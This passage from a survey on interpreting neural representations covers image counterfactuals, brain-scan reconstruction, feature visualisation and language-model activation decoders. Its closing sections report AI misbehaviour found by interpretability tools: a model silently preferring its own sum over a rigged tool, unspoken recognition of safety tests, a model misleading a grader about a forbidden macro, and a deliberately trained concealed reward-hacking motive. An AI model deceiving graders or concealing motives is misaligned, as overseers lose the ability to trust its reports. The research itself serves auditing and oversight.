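where $D$ is the autoencoder's decoder and $y$ contains the original measurements. The first term moves the chosen measurement to its target, the second keeps the others close to their old values, and the third favours common combinations. A diffusion model then draws a nucleus with the new measurements.

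On 300 nuclei, the edited images' measurements closely matched the targets ($R^2$ = 0.94, where 1 is perfect). Without the autoencoder, $R^2$ was −0.42, worse than always returning the average, because the diffusion model hardly changed the image when the requested measurements conflicted. Yang and colleagues also tested ellipses with a fixed shape and random brightness. When they edited the area, the perimeter changed by the right amount and the brightness stayed nearly constant.

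This method explains measurements and does not audit classifiers. Its edits respect correlations in the data, which is a strength here but could be a weakness in an audit. If eyeliner and other signs of sex occur together in the data, such an edit changes all of them, and an auditor can't tell which one changed the classifier's output. Testing eyeliner alone may require a face with an unusual combination of features.

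A related objection is that altered images may fall outside the range of real ones. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, experts could not tell counterfactual photographs of the retina from real ones, but they recognised generated cross-sectional scans more often than chance. Even perfectly realistic images would not show which of the changes the classifier uses. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) therefore builds its images without a trained generator, from the evidence the classifier needs for its answer. This removes the generator's prior but makes the images less realistic, and the classifier may respond differently to images of real patients.

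*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) instead leaves out the classifier and swaps the features that distinguish images of patients from those of healthy people. The aim is to avoid the classifier's biases, which are what an audit is meant to find.

### Editing a foundation model's representation

The newest method joins the two experiments from the start of this section. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, published in October, edit the representation of a frozen general-purpose encoder such as CLIP, decode it with a diffusion model and run the classifier on the result. For everyday photographs, they take the edits from a public dictionary of 6,144 directions in CLIP's representation. To change direction $v_k$, they compute

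$$z' = z + (c_k' - c_k)\,v_k$$

where $c_k$ is the photograph's coefficient for that direction and $c_k'$ the lowest or highest value found in a set of real photographs. This limit keeps each coefficient within its normal range, but the combination of coefficients may still be one that no photograph has. As with unCLIP, the decoder also receives noise computed from the original image.

Bender and colleagues first use a linear approximation of the classifier to predict which edits will change its answer. They then decode those edits into images, count how many change the answer, and check in how many of these the intended coefficient has moved when they re-encode the new image. For a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats, the approximation predicted 444 changed answers for a direction representing a water jet. The classifier's answer changed in 109 cases, and in 92 of these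 the intended coefficient had also moved. Another direction, which an automatic method had named "hertfordshire", ranked second by predicted changes but fell from 309 to 4 after the edits were decoded and tested.

Bender and colleagues planted the water jet as a shortcut. They used a dictionary direction to choose training photographs in which a jet predicted "fireboat", and the method later found that same direction. The test therefore confirms the ranking, but it doesn't show that the dictionary contains every shortcut. After further training on counterfactual images that exposed its errors, the classifier's accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on photographs without a jet and from 98.8% to 99.3% on those with one. The gain was larger on photographs without a jet, where relying on the jet would do the most harm. Because the test used real photographs, faults in the generator can't have produced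 the gain.

The method was also applied to a classifier of freight and passenger railway cars without a planted shortcut. The classifier responded to graffiti, which a 2023 study by Neuhaus and others had already reported, and to rail tracks, which was a new finding. Further training on the images edited for tracks raised the average accuracy over the four combinations of car type and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%. But these edits often recomposed the whole scene, and some left only an empty track, which the classifier labeled a freight car, so the changes in its answers can't be attributed to the rails alone. The check on the coefficient doesn't resolve this problem, because it confirms only that the intended property changed, not that the others stayed the same.

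## Tests of whether images mislead the people who view them

Research on brain scans provides the clearest example of realistic pictures that reveal little about the representation behind them. A person views photographs while an fMRI scanner records signals from thousands of small volumes of the brain (voxels), and researchers use a program to try to reconstruct each photograph from the recording. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined two such programs, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser.

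In both programs, a translator, here a linear regression, first uses the scan to predict the features that networks such as CLIP would compute for the photograph or its captions. A generator, here a diffusion model, then turns these features into a picture. On the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has about 30,000 scans per person, the pictures usually show the right kind of object, and Brain-Diffuser also gets most of the layout right.

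Shirakawa and colleagues then ran the programs on Deeprecon, a dataset whose test photographs come from categories absent from the training data. The programs' pictures still looked realistic but resembled the originals much less. Deeprecon also contains plain geometric shapes, for which the programs produced realistic scenes. An older method, iCNN, searches for an image whose features in an ordinary image classifier match those predicted from the scans. It gave faithful results on both datasets, so the scans did contain information about the shapes.

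The StableDiffusionReconstruction study generated five pictures per scan and presented the one most similar to the original photograph. To test how much this selection matters, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values across the test scans, which removed any connection between scan and photograph. They still obtained convincing pictures when they generated five per scan and selected the best in the same way. If a random picture has a 10% chance of resembling the photograph, the best of five has a 41% chance ($1-0.9^5$).

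Selection works this well only if random pictures resemble the photographs fairly often. They do in the Natural Scene Dataset, because the caption features of its photographs form only about 40 clusters, and a single word such as "giraffe", "airplane" or "tennis" describes most of these clusters. The test photographs come from the same clusters as the training photographs. When Shirakawa and colleagues removed a cluster from training and tested the translator on it, often none of the predicted features matched that cluster.

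### Output dimension collapse

A linear translator can only recombine what it has seen. If $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the feature vectors of the training photographs, its prediction for a new scan is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, y_i$$

where the scan determines the weights $m_i$. Suppose there are two features, one for green ground and one for an animal. The training photographs show only giraffes on grass, with features $(1,1)$, and airplanes on runways, with features $(0,0)$. Every prediction is then a multiple of $(1,1)$. Even if the scan records both features perfectly, the translator turns an empty meadow, $(1,0)$, into roughly $(0.5, 0.5)$, halfway between a giraffe and an airplane. The generator then draws some plausible scene from that.

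Shirakawa and colleagues call this *output dimension collapse*. Adding photographs of empty meadows to the training data would help, but adding more photographs of giraffes and airplanes would not. In their simulations, the translator could identify a new cluster once the training data contained enough different clusters, even with the same number of training samples. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, so the training data does not have to cover the whole feature space.

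*Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) reviews attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures. It notes that the weighted sum can in principle reach any point when there are more training samples than features. But the regression still favours the directions in which the training features vary most, so its predictions stay close to the clusters.

### Controls for a convincing picture

The shuffling experiment is a useful control because if a decoder's outputs look equally good after the representations are shuffled, their quality is not evidence about the representations. Researchers should also show samples they have not selected, or select them at random, as Brain-Diffuser later did when it showed three of five samples. Testing on content unlike the training data, such as the geometric shapes, reveals collapse that an ordinary test set misses.

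Shirakawa and colleagues add a *recovery check*, in which the generator receives a photograph's true features instead of features predicted from a scan. The two programs produced pictures that were similar in content to the originals but visibly different, while iCNN's pictures were close to the originals. Even perfect prediction of the features from scans would therefore not have made the two programs accurate.

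A common score can hide all these faults. In pairwise identification, a reconstruction counts as correct if it is more similar to its own original than to another test picture. Suppose the test pictures fall evenly into $k$ categories, and a method recovers the category and nothing else. It is right half the time when the other picture belongs to the same category and with probability $q$ when it doesn't, so its accuracy is

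$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot 0.5 + \Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)\,q .$$

With $q = 1$, this is 75% for two categories and 95% for ten.

Shirakawa and colleagues explain that realism is now weaker evidence that a reconstruction is faithful than it used to be. Suppose 20% of reconstructions are faithful and all of these look realistic. If only 5% of the unfaithful ones look realistic, 83% of realistic reconstructions are faithful. With a modern generator, perhaps 95% of the unfaithful ones look realistic, and the share falls to 21%.

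Zhang and colleagues propose turning the shuffling control into a number, which they call *neural dependence*. Let $s$ be the average score of the reconstructions and $s_{\text{null}}$ the average score when the same program receives the scan from a different trial. Then

$$\Lambda = s - s_{\text{null}}, \qquad \tilde\Lambda = \frac{s - s_{\text{null}}}{s - s_{\text{chance}}} .$$

$\tilde\Lambda$ depends on which other scan is used. Suppose a program scores 80% where guessing would give 50%. If scans from other categories reduce the score to 50%, $\tilde\Lambda$ is 1, which looks perfect. But if scans from the same category reduce it only to 74%, $\tilde\Lambda$ is 0.2, so only a fifth of the score above chance depends on the particular picture.

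Zhang and colleagues have not validated the measure on independent data, and they note that a positive value within a category doesn't prove that the visible details are correct. The measure also depends on the underlying score, and different scores can give conflicting results. For example, in two tests of iCNN's reconstructions of imagined pictures, guessing would be right 50% of the time. People were right 67% of the time for simple shapes and 70% for complex scenes, while an automatic comparison using CLIP was right 42% of the time for the two together.

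### From brain scans to network activations

Some of these problems are smaller for neural networks, because a researcher can compute activations exactly and for as many photographs as needed. A decoder trained directly on a frozen encoder also needs no translator, so every ordinary reconstruction is a recovery check. But a world model's predictor plays much the same role as the translator. Wanaskar and colleagues in effect ran a recovery check when they decoded the real future representation alongside the predicted one.

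The generator can invent details whether it works from a network's representation or a brain scan, and selecting the best samples is equally misleading for both. Narrow training data are also a problem. For example, the ImageNet decoder of Bordes and colleagues failed on maps of street scenes. Shuffling the representations is an easy control. If a decoder receives the representation of a different dog of the same breed and its output resembles the original photograph just as well, the output shows the breed and not the individual dog. With a network, researchers can also change a single property of the input and encode it again, as Dosovitskiy and Brox did with the blue apple, but they can't do this with an existing scan.

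### Seeing a detector's mistakes

Human studies test whether viewers learn something from such pictures. An early one, known as HOGgles, examined object detectors that receive only HOG features, the record of edge directions described earlier. Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012), in *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, decoded the features of regions where a detector had wrongly reported a person, chair or car. One region showed only water, but its decoded picture looked like a car. They concluded that the features caused the errors, and that more data or a better learning algorithm would probably not remove such errors.

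To test whether decoded pictures conveyed what was in the features, researchers decoded the features of 2,000 image regions and asked three crowdworkers to assign each picture to one of 20 categories. People chose the right category 38.3% of the time with the best decoder, compared with 19.1% with the usual diagram of edge directions and 5% by guessing. Doctoral students in computer vision reached only 23.3% with the diagram. The decoder that reproduced pixels most accurately ranked third of four, at 28.2%.

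In another experiment, people took the place of the detector. For each of several categories, they viewed decoded pictures of about 5,000 regions that the detector had picked out, about a fifth of them correctly. Each region was judged by 25 people. They did as well as the detector at recognizing cars, slightly better at recognizing chairs, and slightly worse at recognizing people. Vondrick and colleagues attribute the worse result to a human tendency to see figures in abstract drawings. Any blurry reconstruction could mislead in this way, because the viewer, and not only the decoder, can fill in details.

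When people saw the original photographs of the chair regions, they made almost no mistakes. Vondrick and colleagues take the difference as a measure of what HOG discards, but some of it must come from the decoder. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), a later version of the study, describes a much slower method that ran for days and recovered finer detail from the same features.

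### Letting people use the controls

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people understand the coordinates of a generative model by having them operate it. Participants tried to match a target picture by changing a second picture with one slider per coordinate, and could skip a target after 30 or 45 seconds. Someone who knows what each slider does can match the target quickly, while others have to try the sliders one after another.

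The first experiment used the hearts, ovals and squares known from the β-VAE, as well as curves made of a line and a wave. For these, Ross and colleagues could build a model whose coordinates were the true factors. Thirty crowdworkers did the slider task, 15 for each collection. A second experiment with handwritten digits had 15 people for each model. The table gives the share of targets they matched, always with five continuous coordinates:

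| Pictures | Ordinary autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 15% | 51% | 75% (true factors) |
| Curves | 34% | 63% | 83% (true factors) |
| Digits | 38% | 40% | 73% (trained with digit labels) |

The best model for digits had a separate control for choosing the digit. All ten students interviewed found this model easier to understand than the autoencoder, and they often gave its coordinates similar names.

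Another 60 crowdworkers received fixed pictures instead of sliders, either latent traversals or examples of low, medium and high values. They had to say whether one coordinate of a new picture was low, medium or high. This task did not reliably separate the models. With examples of the curves, people were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. Participants in a pilot study said they matched pictures by eye without working out what the coordinate meant. Some true factors were also hard to judge because a shape turned by almost 360 degrees looks like one that has hardly turned. A viewer can therefore answer correctly without understanding the coordinate, or understand it and still answer wrongly.

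In the digit slider experiment, Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who matched none of the seven targets. This probably raised scores on the hardest models, so the real differences between models may be larger. People are also more likely to match a target by luck when a model can generate only a narrow range of images. That doesn't explain why people did best with one of the digit models, because it reconstructed digits more accurately than another model on which they did worse.

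### Images that maximise a unit

A different kind of generated image is meant to show what a single unit of a network responds to. A program starts from noise and changes the pixels to increase the activation $a_u$ of the unit $u$:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; \big[a_u(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

$R$ penalises unnatural pictures, as it does in the search for a matching image. An alternative is to show the real photographs that activate the unit most.

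Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared how well optimised images and photographs help people predict what activates a unit. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. In the first experiment, 10 participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident and faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people replicated these results, and experts did no better than laypeople.

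*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) found that optimised images were no better than photographs at helping people predict a unit's activation, and that neither helped much. Supporters of optimised images argue that photographs can mislead because features occur together. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs will also show the rest of the dogs' faces, while an optimised image might isolate the eyes. To test this, the study showed crowdworkers, 50 in each of five conditions, two copies of a photograph with a plain-coloured square covering a different part of each, and asked which copy activated the unit more. They were right about 67% of the time with optimised images, 66% to 67% with photographs or other kinds of example, and 60% with no examples.

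*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first task to nine networks and 767 units, with over 1,900 participants. Photographs were more helpful than optimised images for every network. Adversarial training substantially improved the optimised images of a ResNet-50, but they were still much less helpful than photographs. Larger networks and larger training sets did not make units easier to understand.

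Newer methods may produce better images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeated the task with the covered squares for units in the output layer, with 174 participants, and found that the choice of visualisation method affected how often people were right. *VITAL* (2025) reports a study of 58 people in which its images were easier to name and looked more like the photographs that activate a unit. This resemblance is a weaker test than whether the images help people predict the unit's response to new photographs.

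In the most recent large study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found that people can score above chance when choosing between two photographs, even without seeing any strongly activating examples. They replaced those examples with photographs from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People were still right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could use the weakly activating examples to rule out one of the answers. In the 2023 study, the ResNet had scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Measured from the new baselines, the transformer comes out ahead, at almost 27 points above baseline compared with 23 for the ResNet.

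Comparisons between networks are therefore doubtful, but the advantage of photographs over optimised images is probably real. In one condition, Borowski and colleagues showed participants a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, so they had nothing to help them rule out an answer. Participants were right 73% of the time with a photograph and 65% with an optimised image.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without this shortcut. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a learned dictionary, to find features, or directions in the activations, of six vision transformers. Participants saw an optimised image, nine photographs and heatmaps of where a feature was active. They then either clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph or described it in words. The analysis covers 377 participants. On a scale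 where 50 is chance, the clicks scored 86 for a transformer trained with labels and between 71 and about 80 for DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP.

People felt most confident when describing DINOv2's features, but those features had the lowest score for clicks, and people's descriptions of them agreed least. Viewers' confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they have understood a feature. Because everyone saw all three kinds of evidence together, the study can't show whether the optimised images helped or misled them.

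### Visualisations unrelated to a network's behaviour

An optimised image can also be wrong about the unit itself. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a network in which a unit responds to feathers in photographs while its optimised image shows a doughnut. They combined a feather unit $F$ and a doughnut unit $D$ with a small classifier $E$, which returns 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that arise during optimisation. With a large constant $k$, and with $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replacing negative values by zero, the new unit is

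$$A = [D - kE]_+ + [F - k(1-E)]_+ .$$

The first term is zero for a photograph, so $A$ equals $F$, and the second term is zero during optimisation, so $A$ equals $D$. Geirhos and colleagues used this circuit to make every unit in the last layer of a network produce a different unit's image. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They used another method to make all 512 units in a layer of a ResNet-50 produce almost the same image without any loss of accuracy. A company could use these methods to hide a network's behaviour from an auditor who relies on such images.

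Ordinary networks contain no such circuit, but they may still process optimised images differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in Inception-V1, a classifier from 2014. In the first two thirds of its layers, the activations for an optimised image of a category were about as similar to those for photographs of other categories as to those for photographs of the same category. They became more similar to those for photographs of the same category only in the last third. The test covered one network and one way of making the images.

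They also proved that knowing which images activate a unit most and least doesn't guarantee any useful prediction of how it responds to other images. Suppose a unit's activation depends only on brightness and rises from 0 for a black image to 1 for a white one. It might stay near 0 until the image is almost white, or be near 1 as soon as the image is no longer black. The two extreme images are the same in both cases, but a medium grey gives an activation near 0 in the first and near 1 in the second. For any rule that predicts a unit's activation from its extremes, there is a unit with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. Always guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than that. The theorem covers neural networks, including trained ones, and even functions that only ever increase.

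The theorem describes the worst case, and the participants who were right 82% of the time did learn something from optimised images. But the photographs they judged had extreme activations. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used less extreme photographs, people's accuracy fell sharply, as the theorem would suggest. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to find hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always together with other evidence. Photographs are not a complete safeguard either, because other researchers have shown how to manipulate which photographs activate a unit most.

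The doughnut trick would not affect a decoder trained on a frozen encoder, since the encoder processes only real photographs. A search for a matching image is more vulnerable because it runs artificial images through the encoder at every step. Such a search could return a doughnut that gives $A$ the same activation as a photograph of feathers.

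## Turning language-model activations into text and back

A decoder for a language model has to return text instead of an image. Some early ones worked on text embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole passage and that search systems use to find similar ones. In 2023, Morris and others trained a model to reconstruct text from its embedding. Over several rounds, their program embedded its draft, compared the result with the target embedding and revised the draft. It recovered most short passages word for word.

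### Recovering the prompt

The activations inside a language model identify their input completely. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove this for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots. Take two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, and let $r(s;\theta)$ be the activation at the last token (a word or part of a word) when the model has weights $\theta$. The squared distance

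$$\|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2$$

is a very smooth function of the weights. Functions of this kind are either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of landing on it. A single choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues show how to construct one. Randomly initialised weights therefore separate the prompts with probability 1, and ordinary training preserves this. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same activation.

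Nikolaou and colleagues also recover prompts in practice. An activation depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so their program tries tokens in the first position until the activation matches, then repeats this for each later position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a ten-token prompt needs at most a million trials, although there are $10^{50}$ possible prompts. The program requires the activations at every position. The last activation would be enough in principle, but they leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes recovery as a problem with a single correct answer that is difficult to compute.

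This result is important for privacy. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) concludes that any system that stores or transmits activations is handling a practically lossless copy of the user's input. The result is less useful for interpretation because only one prompt produces each activation, so every fact about the prompt counts as retained in both early and late layers.

Recovering a prompt from an activation doesn't show what the model has computed from that prompt. If the prompt is "4 × 7 =", anyone who recovers it can work out 28, even if the model hadn't done any arithmetic when it produced the activation. An auditor usually has the prompt already and wants to know what the model has concluded from it.

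### Asking a model about activations

One way to interpret an activation is to have a language model describe it. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, insert the activation into a prompt that asks for a description, without any special training. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) warns that a plausible description may be wrong, because familiar word associations can override the activation. Its method proposes candidate phrases and scores each one by how well it agrees with the activation. The paper tests this on two similar puzzles, one of which contains a contradiction. The model gave the same answer to both, but the method produced the phrase "contradiction between the statements" only for the contradictory one.

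LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations. The activations come from conversations in which a known instruction, such as to bring up quantum mechanics, shaped the replies. Activation Oracles, which Karvonen and others introduced in 2025, extend this training. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they also learn to answer yes/no questions and to predict the tokens before or after an activation.

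Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports that its oracles can recover information that fine-tuning put into a model and that doesn't appear in the input text. In one test, an oracle extracted a secret word from the activations of a model trained to play Taboo, in which the model gives hints about the word but never states it.

Other researchers had less success. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that many answers were too vague to be proved wrong. It also describes *text inversion*, in which an oracle infers the nearby text from the activation and paraphrases it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest gains from better training data. A more basic limitation is that researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they know. The question can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?"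 may answer yes simply because that is plausible.

### Training on reconstruction

Training on reconstruction rewards a model for descriptions from which a second model can closely rebuild the activation, so it needs no labelled answers. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed such a design in 2023. In 2026, Chalnev and, separately, a team at Anthropic built working versions.

Chalnev's *Cycle consistent activation oracles* turns activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, into text descriptions, then rebuilds the activations from the text. The descriptions were specific enough that, in 95.7% of cases, the rebuilt vector was closer to the original activation than to any other in a set of 1,000. Their content was less accurate. For a story in which Alice gives Bob apples, one description mentioned Sarah and marbles.

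In an arithmetic test with two-digit answers, the description contained the correct first digit 52% of the time and never the exact answer. A linear probe on the same activations got the first digit right every time, so the activations contained information that the descriptions left out. Chalnev also points out that a verbalizer could infer the prompt from the activation and do the arithmetic itself, so a correct answer wouldn't prove that the target model had computed it.

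### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic's version is the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues run text through a target model whose weights stay fixed. They record the activation $h$ at one token and one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the network, and rescale it to length 1.

The verbalizer $V$ is a language model with the same architecture as the target. Its fixed prompt contains a request to explain a vector and a placeholder token for that vector. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the placeholder's embedding, and the verbalizer writes a text $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor $R$ has only the target's layers up to the one under study. It processes $z$ inside another fixed prompt, and a learned affine map turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction $R(z)$.

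Plain copies of the target model can't do this, because they have never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would need to consider to predict the next word. For a history text that breaks off in the middle of "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty", the summary mentions the unfinished name, the formal style and the account of a cabinet meeting. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude writes the summaries from the text, so at this stage the verbalizer is learning from guesses about what the activations contain.

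Both halves then train together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim V(\cdot\,|\,h).$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the text as input and the activation as the target. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through its discrete word choices. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with lower reconstruction error more likely. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, the last becomes more likely and the first less likely.

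The formula doesn't require readable text. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text while reconstruction improved. To keep the text readable, the verbalizer's training also includes a penalty for drifting away from an earlier model:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\|h-R(z)\|^2\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(V(\cdot\,|\,h)\,\|\,V_0(\cdot\,|\,h)\big)$$

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained their own NLAs on Qwen3-8B, using the warm-started verbalizer as $V_0$ and setting $\beta$ to 0.01.

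Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing $\bar h$ gives 0, and exact recovery gives 1. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4. After that, the FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the training adds about the same amount. The NLAs for three Claude models ended at 0.6 to 0.8. Training one for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

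FVE is a stricter measure than cosine similarity, which Chalnev reports as about 0.8. For activations of length 1, the denominator in FVE equals $1-\|\bar h\|^2$. Suppose $\|\bar h\|^2$ is 0.5 because the activations have much in common. A reconstruction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 then has a squared error of $2(1-0.8)=0.4$ and an FVE of only 0.2. A reconstruction that always pointed in the average direction would have an average cosine similarity of 0.71.

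FVE also doesn't measure how useful the explanations are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether graders could use the explanations to recover known facts about the input or the model's behaviour. The results improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly, such as from 83% to 86% on one task. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tasks.

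### Three cases from Claude Opus 4.6

The explanations often contain invented details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read them for recurring themes and check their conclusions by other means. In one case, they gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The explanation of its activations at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit.

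To test whether this reflected a plan, they edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original text $z$ and the edited text $z'$ into vectors, and they added the difference to the activation at the line break:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{R(z')-R(z)}{\|R(z')-R(z)\|}$$

Using the difference cancels errors that both reconstructions share. When the strength $\alpha$ was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

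The edited explanation contains the word "mouse", so the added vector might merely promote that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. Its prompt included a rule that rewards even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model in the same way, odd answers became more common than with a random vector. The effect depends on small details of the prompt and doesn't appear in the public version of the model. Both experiments test the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer, because a vector made from the word "mouse" could change the rhyme even if the original activation contained no plan.

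In the second case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that mentioned vodka, the model replied in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the right language long before the model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

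This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The discovery is good evidence because the examples exist whether or not the explanations are accurate. Retraining the model without them would show whether they caused the behaviour.

In the third case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the explanations, it had worked out 491 beforehand and used that result. Deception came up in the explanations only at the token where the model gave the answer, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. They checked the claim that the model used its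 own result with an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly parts of an activation affect an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The graph supports the explanations' account of the calculation, but it doesn't test the interpretation about deception.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

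Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it recognises them as tests. Researchers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but the model may not mention it. One of Anthropic's tests gives Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined and wrote nothing about a test, but an explanation of its activations contained the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

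To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and generated an explanation for each token. A language model then judged whether any of the explanations referred to a test. Its judgments agreed with those of two researchers on 97% of 186 explanations. Anthropic reports such references in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, and on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a common programming benchmark. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

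The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own text. On the blackmail test, however, the model's written reasoning mentioned a test more often than the explanations did. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response with thousands, but even the explanations for tokens right next to a written mention of a test did not refer to one.

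The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each explanation had a 0.1% chance of referring to a test by mistake, sampling 50 per response would flag about 5% of responses ($1-0.999^{50}$), and a 0.5% chance would flag about 22%. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that such mistakes are rare there, but they may be more common for text that looks like an exam question. Some flagged explanations only describe a problem as fitting the format of SWE-bench, so the model may have recognised the problem's source without expecting anyone to grade it.

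Nobody can directly observe whether a model represents a situation as a test, so the researchers tried to change that representation and checked whether the measured rate changed too. In all six evaluations where they tried this, the rate rose when they added a vector for "this is a test" to the model's activations and fell when they subtracted it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. This lowered the rate or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were within the noise. The rewriting is the more independent check, because the vector changes the activations that the verbalizer reads, so some effect on the explanations was likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend comparing rates between conditions rather than reading 20% as the strength of a belief.

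Anthropic has also used NLAs to look for hidden reasoning about grading. During training, Claude Mythos Preview received a programming task that prohibited macros. The model used one anyway and added a variable declaring that it had not. The NLA explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader. The model's system card, the safety report published with it, has sections on unspoken awareness of tests and graders. Bazzani and Mossing report from the system card of the later Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers used NLAs during training to find cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned.

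### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

In these cases, no one knows for certain what the model was doing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately trained to have a particular motive. The model was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. It then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this.

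An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model. To succeed, it had to discover that the model had learned about these biases, not just list its odd habits. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs, and agents with other interpretability tools in less than 3%. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found explanations describing this as a known bias of reward models. The NLA's training texts did not include the invented documents.

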